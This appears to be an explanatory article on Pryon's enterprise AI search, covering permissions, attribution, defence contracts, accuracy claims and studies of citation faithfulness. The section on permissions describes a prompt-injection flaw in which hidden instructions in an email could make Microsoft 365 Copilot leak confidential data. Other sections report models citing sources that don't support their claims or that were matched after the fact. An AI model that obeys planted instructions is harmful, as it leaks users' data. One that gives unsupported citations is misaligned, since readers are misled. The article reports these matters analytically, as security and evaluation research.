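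Now suppose the software checks permissions after the model has written its answer. With access to every shop's records, the model writes that the chain sold 1,300 cones, of which 320 came from Harbour. A filter then removes the links to the other shops' records. The manager can't open them, but can subtract 320 from 1,300 and learn that the other two shops sold 980. Blocking the whole answer would stop the leak, but it would also withhold the Harbour figure, which the manager is allowed to see.

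Filtering out forbidden passages after the search but before the writing is safer, but it can leave the software with nothing to use. If the software keeps only the ten best passages and all ten come from documents the user isn't allowed to see, the filter removes them all, even if the eleventh passage was permitted. To avoid this, the software has to check permissions before it ranks the passages.

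The example also shows that Jablokov wants the software to do more than look things up. Nobody at the chain has written "1,300" in a document, so there is no passage to quote. The software has to find the days with a high of 73, match them to the sales records and add up the cones. It can cite the records, but a reader checking the answer must also check the sum and the choice about sorbet.

### Why he wants sources named

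Jablokov's reason for attribution has more to do with trust than with error rates. He told Krietzberg that Pryon deliberately credits whoever wrote the document or recorded the video because "people do not trust technology" but do trust other people. He said the aim was to bring users closer to other people, whereas most companies would have said closer to knowledge.

As a description of how people behave, this contradicts his own complaint that users trust chatbots far too much. It is more defensible if he means whom people *ought* to trust. A technician who knows that the cooling time came from the engineer who designed the pump can judge how much weight to give it, and can phone the engineer if the instruction looks odd, which is impossible when a chatbot answers from its training data alone.

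A citation leads the reader to a document, but not always to a person. Committees write policies, staff copy old templates, and the engineer who wrote a document may have retired years ago. To deliver what Jablokov describes, a customer would have to create and maintain a record of who is responsible for each document, which Pryon's software can then display.

### Defence and national security

Jablokov sees AI as part of the competition between great powers, and told Krietzberg that his field now has to ask what its technology means for "a future American way of life and our allies". For Pryon, this means the software must run where secret data is kept. If the system is air-gapped, users can't accidentally send a document to an outside chatbot through it, and hidden instructions in a file can't make it send data over the internet.

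Those instructions could still distort an answer. An air gap also requires the customer to run an LLM locally, bring in updates by hand and do without live outside data, so the system couldn't answer the ice cream question, which needs a weather report.

Pryon's best-documented defence project, DTO Wingman, is much less secret. It is a chatbot built for the website of the Air Force's Digital Transformation Office, Pryon's first federal client. According to Pryon, the early version was slow and often gave correct but insufficient answers, which left users dissatisfied. Pryon later added a report generator and an email drafter.

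The unnamed organisation in Pryon's case study is probably the same office, since it too has a custom chatbot on its website that answers military and civilian users' questions from "ePubs" and regulations in many languages. The chatbot went live in 2024 and covers more than 150,000 pages. It handles about 1,000 queries a month, or roughly 33 a day, which is light use for a public defence website. Pryon's estimate that it saves 2,000 hours a year is based on an assumption that each query saves ten minutes.

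Wingman also answers from public Air Force publications, Defense Department instructions and federal regulations. It is a fair test of search across a large collection, but it doesn't test document-level permissions because everyone may read everything. Pryon described a plan, saying the office was "set to be" its first client at Impact Level 5, a security level for sensitive but unclassified defence data. Mahl told VentureBeat about an on-premises customer with 400,000 technical documents and 5,000 users, but didn't name it.

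The contract records are more reliable, but the sums are small. HigherGov's *W5170126CA110* (2026), a commercial copy of federal contract data, lists a $1,999,595 Army award to Pryon, made after six bids and running from 1 April 2026 to 1 October 2027. The government's notice of the research topic, *AI-enabled Portfolio Management* (2025), does not name Pryon but matches the award in topic number, length and price limit.

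The Army wants a prototype that checks requests for new software, hardware and services against what the Army already owns or has under contract, so that it doesn't buy the same thing twice. According to the notice, a first working version was due within 120 days of the award, around the end of July 2026. Only winners of an Army prize competition could bid, so Pryon had passed at least one round of outside judging.

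Sweetspot's *PRYON INCORPORATED*, an entry in a directory of federal contractors, lists three more awards, together worth $1,650,494. One came from Washington Headquarters Services, which provides support services to the Pentagon, and two came from the Navy. These awards and the Army contract total about $3.65 million, compared with the more than $160 million Pryon has raised from investors. The total probably understates Pryon's government business, because agencies often buy software through resellers and neither database shows an Air Force award that would explain Wingman.

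Pryon's material names other agencies, but doesn't show that all of them use its software. The company says it has worked with the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, on a tool for support agents. It says the FBI uses generative AI, but not that the FBI uses Pryon. NCMS's *Pryon AI for USCG Aviation Logistics Center Operation Support* describes what the software could do for Coast Guard aircraft maintenance, and reads as a proposal.

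Jablokov also worries about American dependence on chips made in Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI processors. An air gap doesn't reduce that dependence, since an isolated system needs the same chips. Software that needs fewer of them would help a little, and Jablokov says Pryon designs for scarcity. He told Krietzberg that 70 percent of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, fail within 36 months, which would mean that any break in supply quickly left users short of chips. That figure looks too high. The hardware faults Meta reported from training Llama 3 in 2024 imply a rate nearer a quarter over three years, even counting every fault as a dead chip.

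### The memory layer

By July 2025, when TechIntelPro's *Pryon Wins 2025 AI Breakthrough Award for Memory Layer Technology* (2025) appeared, Pryon was presenting its product as memory for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Mahl makes most of the case for this. In Computer Weekly's *Pryon*, he argues that company AI projects fail more often because the model lacks context than because the model is poor. He says models supply "language and reasoning", while memory supplies facts, business rules, past work and each user's preferences. Jablokov had earlier made the same division, with a shorter list on the memory side.

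Mahl also warns that a company which keeps this memory with OpenAI or Anthropic becomes an "organisational context hostage", unable to change models without losing what its assistant has learned. The worry is sensible, although moving the memory to Pryon would make the company dependent on Pryon. His evidence is weaker. He says that the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 "wiped" the memory of GPT-4o, and that users' anger showed how much memory matters. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o but hadn't erased users' saved memories, and many users missed the older model's manner.

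The new product changes Jablokov's design in ways that Mahl doesn't discuss. It takes in tickets, emails and chats as well as documents, and nobody approves an email before it is sent. An engineer's guess in a chat could become a source of fact alongside the official manual. Mahl has a reason to want this material because he blames failed projects partly on know-how that stays in chat threads. But a system that uses it has to show the user which sources the company endorses.

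Agents also make permissions harder to enforce. When an agent queries the memory on behalf of the Harbour manager, the u in the formula must be the manager. If the agent has its own account with access to all three shops, the manager can get the chain's figures by asking the agent. Mahl says Pryon preserves role-based security, which is necessary here, but the customer must also make sure every agent passes on the identity of the person it is working for.

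Attribution may be the part of the system that agents weaken most. Jablokov wanted sources named so that a person could decide whether to trust another person. If an agent looks up the pump's cooling time and schedules the restart itself, it receives the citation along with the answer, but the technician may never see it.

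## Can general-purpose assistants do the same job? The evidence on both sides

The companies that make chatbots now sell much of what Jablokov found missing from them in 2023, so a firm that already pays for one of these assistants can fairly ask what Pryon would add. In October 2025 OpenAI gave the business versions of ChatGPT a feature called company knowledge. It searches a customer's messages, shared folders and other systems, cites what it used, and shows each employee only what that person could already open. Google launched Gemini Enterprise the same month with similar connections and permission checks. Anthropic gave Claude a company-wide search and a link to Microsoft 365. All three companies exclude business customers' data from training by default.

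Even precise citations no longer set Pryon apart. Pryon advertises citations that point to the exact sentence, but *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Citations API, a tool for software developers that points to the exact characters in a source document.

Jablokov's answer is his aircraft comparison, in which the laboratories make a superb engine but leave out the rest of the plane. He told Krietzberg that they would stay out of that work because designing the door handle for an aircraft toilet would "bore them to tears". The laboratories have since built many of those parts themselves. Pryon now calls OpenAI's tools for building agents a "fantastic assembly line" that will turn out clunky agents if the components are cheap. This is a narrower claim, that the laboratories can supply the system but Pryon's components for reading documents and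 finding passages are better.

Some customers still need something other than a general-purpose assistant. Few suppliers can run everything air-gapped, for instance, though Google has sold an air-gapped version of Gemini since 2025.

Mahl objects to dependence on one vendor. In the Computer Weekly article, Pryon's executives grant that the model vendors' own memory features are "robust and powerful", but warn that these tie a customer to a model that may fall behind or go up in price. Activant Capital's *The Last AI Switching Cost?* (2026) casts some doubt on that warning. The investment firm argued in April 2026 that vendors would gain control partly by holding the record of how a business works, but withdrew that part of the argument in August. If Activant is right, customers can leave OpenAI more easily than Mahl fears, and can also leave Pryon more easily.

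### How often the answers are right

Pryon has raised the accuracy figure it claims, apparently without publishing a test to support it. Jablokov told Leaders in 2023 that the software was more than 90 percent accurate from the first day. In a July press release, Pryon (2025) promised "95%+ accuracy" and quoted Mahl saying that the memory layer "eliminates" the risk of hallucination. Pryon's *Future-proof your product with AI*, a page for software companies, offers "95%+ recall, faithfulness, and relevance". None of these statements includes the number of questions, the kind of documents or who marked the answers.

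The three measures on that last page also differ from accuracy. Recall is the share of useful passages that the search finds. Faithfulness is whether the answer agrees with the passages, and relevance is whether the answer addresses the question. A system could score well on all three and still give the technician last year's cooling time if last year's manual is in the collection.

The press release's figure for retrieval accuracy, over 90 percent, also seems too low for the answer accuracy it claims. A system that answers only from documents shouldn't be right much more often than it finds the right document. The figures would be consistent if "over 90" meant 96, or if Pryon left out the questions its software declined to answer, but a buyer can't tell without seeing the test.

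Taken at face value, 90 percent accuracy means 1,000 wrong answers in 10,000 questions, or about ten months' use of Pryon's Defense Department chatbot. Accuracy is lower on questions with several steps, like the one about ice cream cones. If each step is right 90 percent of the time and errors are independent, a three-step answer has every step right about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 95 percent per step, that rises to about 86 percent. Real errors tend to cluster, because a messy collection can cause mistakes at every step of the same answer, so the true figure might be somewhat better, but it would still be well below the advertised one.

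Pryon's researchers make more cautious claims than its press office. Bhattacharjee, Rennie and Goel write in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations with Fine-Grained Attribution* that RAG alone is not enough to eliminate hallucinations, and that a model can still invent facts when the search has found the right text.

Independent testers found the same thing in law. In the spring of 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to GPT-4 and three research tools that use RAG (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). LexisNexis had promised lawyers "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers, most of them at Stanford, registered their questions in advance so that they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong, and they marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported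 it. They counted refusals and answers without proper support as "incomplete".

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the specialist products, so Jablokov was right that grounding helps. But GPT-4 answered without searching any documents. Buyers can now choose between a specialist product and a general-purpose assistant that can search the same files. The study did not compare those two options, and all four systems it tested are old.

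Of the three tools, Ask Practical Law AI is the most useful test of Jablokov's argument because it most resembles his closed collection of approved documents. It answered only from articles by the publisher's own lawyers, yet it hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, which searched a far larger body of law. It also left most questions without a proper answer, a drawback of a small approved collection that an accuracy figure may not show.

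Many of the errors came from misreading real sources. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held. It also reported that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a federal question, which no state court can do.

The newer tests of grounded answers come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Salesforce (2026) tested its own RAG system on questions about company PDFs and got 65 percent right. Improving how the software reads the files raised the figure to 84.4 percent, which still left nearly one answer in six wrong. Accuracy improved most on text that ran across several columns or pages, from 11.9 percent to 67.1 percent. This is good evidence that components matter, and it concerns work Pryon says it does well.

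Some evidence suggests that specialist search can beat an AI laboratory's. OGX, an open-source project, compared its search with the one OpenAI offers developers and scored higher on three of four public collections. On its best collection, its score for ranking the top ten results was 29.6 percent higher. OGX ran the test itself, and because its software is openly available, the result supports specialist search more than it supports buying Pryon. Pinecone, which sells search technology to companies, concedes that accuracy still breaks down on the hardest collections.

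A buyer would most like to see Pryon and a current assistant answer the same questions from the same files, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

Jablokov's original complaint was about answers that models give from memory. The number of false answers of this kind depends on both how much a model has learned and how often it guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that measures guessing, which a buyer would miss by comparing only the number of correct answers. For example, two models might each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses wrong on half of the other 30, it gives 15 wrong answers, while a model that guesses wrong on a tenth of them and declines to answer the rest gives three.

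### Whether the sources support the answers

A citation helps only if the source supports the sentence it is attached to. In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Wu and colleagues used a system called SourceCheckup to check this in AI answers to medical questions. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, the sources it cited did not support about 30 percent of its individual statements.

Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC gave 130 research questions to 14 newer models, then fetched each cited web page and had another model check it against the claim. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the links nearly always worked, and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the specific claim only 39 percent of the time for GPT-5 Mini, the worst of these models, and 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, the best.

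The method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the researchers applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the citation wasn't intended to support. They also tested research on the open web, where pages are far messier than a company's approved manuals.

When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make up to 150 searches and other tool calls instead of two, the share of its claims that were supported fell from 79 percent to 17 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80 percent to 58 percent. These results favour Jablokov's preference for a few well-chosen passages. They also raise a concern about Pryon's newer business, since agents that work through long tasks may make many searches.

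Pryon has published one test of its own citations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often the cited passages fully supported a claim:

| Model | Pryon's own questions | Public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 77.8% | 91.4% |
| Pryon | 82.4% | 92.7% |

Pryon scored higher than GPT-4 on both sets of questions, but its lead fell from nearly five points on its own questions to about one on questions that anyone can check. On its own questions, more than one in six of Pryon's claims still lacked full support. The article is undated and cites work from July 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models customers would choose between today.

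It is also unclear whether citing single sentences, which Pryon treats as a selling point, improves citations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested models of four sizes and found that requiring fine-grained citations lowered attribution quality by at least 16 percent. Citing whole paragraphs tended to work best. Pryon's researchers, by contrast, report that their fine-grained method improved both answers and citations. Their training may have helped the model avoid the problem. But their table compares Pryon with GPT models and includes no version of Pryon's model without the method, so it can't show whether the method caused the improvement.

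A citation can also be correct by luck. Suppose the model learned in training that pumps of this type usually cool for 30 minutes. It writes "30 minutes", finds the same figure in the manual, and cites the manual. The technician gets the right answer and a source that supports it. But if the manufacturer then changes the figure to 45, the model may still write 30 because it never relied on the manual.

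Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) called this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* and tested for it. They had Command R+, a model Cohere built for RAG, answer questions with citations. They then added a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked the question again. The phrase added no new information, so if the model now cited the altered document, it was probably just matching words.

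Command R+ cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the researchers had picked that document at random, and in 57 percent when they had picked one that the model had identified as relevant but had not cited. The researchers overstate this result in their abstract, where they describe up to 57 percent of citations as unfaithful. The figure covers only one model in a test designed to induce unfaithful citations, and a relevant document might have deserved a citation anyway.

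Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the work in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, adding a control that the earlier design lacked. They found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. They also found that three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from, and one did slightly worse. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) suggests why the problem is hard to fix. Inside one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, citation depended heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same names appeared in the answer and the document.

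An extractive answer avoids most of this because the software copies the words from the document it names. That is the best technical argument for Jablokov's original design, but it applies less as Pryon moves towards generated answers and agents.

### What permissions cannot stop

Pryon and the business assistants both promise to follow a company's existing permissions, so a salary spreadsheet shared by mistake is a problem for both. Keeping permissions accurate is hard, and Pryon's *Enterprise Memory for Agentic AI* lists this among the reasons AI projects stall. It says that labelling documents by hand invites "compliance slips", and that checking permissions for every query can double the delay or risk a leak. Pryon presents these as problems its product solves.

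Prompt injection can succeed even when every permission is correct. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses OpenAI's models and opens only the files its user may open. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could pass confidential information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

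Access rules did not help because the attack used the employee's own access. They can still reduce the number of ways to attack, since, as Okta's *How to Secure RAG Workflows* points out, a model never retrieves a document that the rules block, whatever the document contains. But Okta, which sells identity software, treats hidden instructions and tampered source documents as separate threats that need their own defences.

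Pryon's design is nearly immune to hidden instructions in one setting, when the software quotes a passage and a person reads it. The instruction would appear on the technician's screen as a strange sentence. But an attacker who could alter the manual could still plant a false cooling time, and the software would quote it exactly and name the source.

The exemption no longer applies once an LLM writes the answer. Pryon lets customers send retrieved passages to outside models such as GPT-4. Its optional web search brings in text that nobody at the company has approved. Its memory layer takes in emails, which Aim Security found could be used to attack Copilot. In these settings Pryon needs the same defences as Microsoft or OpenAI.

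### Who got the sensitive work

Jablokov told Krietzberg in February 2025 that the laboratories were not in the business of supplying the whole system. Five months later, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a site that offered Gemini to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors, and it added ChatGPT early in 2026. Actual spending may be much lower than the $200 million ceilings. By comparison, Pryon's traceable federal awards total about $3.65 million.

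The contracts are no evidence of how often the answers are right, and GenAI.mil began with unclassified work. But general-purpose models had also reached secret networks. Claude got there through Palantir, a defence software company that supplied the secure system around it. This fits the aircraft comparison fairly well, since the laboratory made the engine and another company built the plane, though that company was Palantir rather than Pryon.

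Mahl's warning about dependence gained support in February 2026, when the department and Anthropic clashed over the company's refusal to allow Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic sued. An office that had built its work around Claude had to plan for losing it. Software that can switch between models, as Pryon's can, would have made that easier, but many other products can do this too.

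Jablokov's forecast about the wider market has until June 2028 to come true. He told Hoffman in June 2023 that within five years "brands that nobody's heard of today" would hold dominant positions, and he compared the big technology companies to Nokia and BlackBerry before their fall. He was right that upstarts could beat them, since OpenAI and Anthropic are much younger than Google and Microsoft and make leading models. But OpenAI was already famous when he spoke, Anthropic had already released Claude, and Google is still among the leaders. DeepSeek comes closest to his unknown brands. It started the month after the interview and was known around the world by early 2025, but it does not dominate the market.
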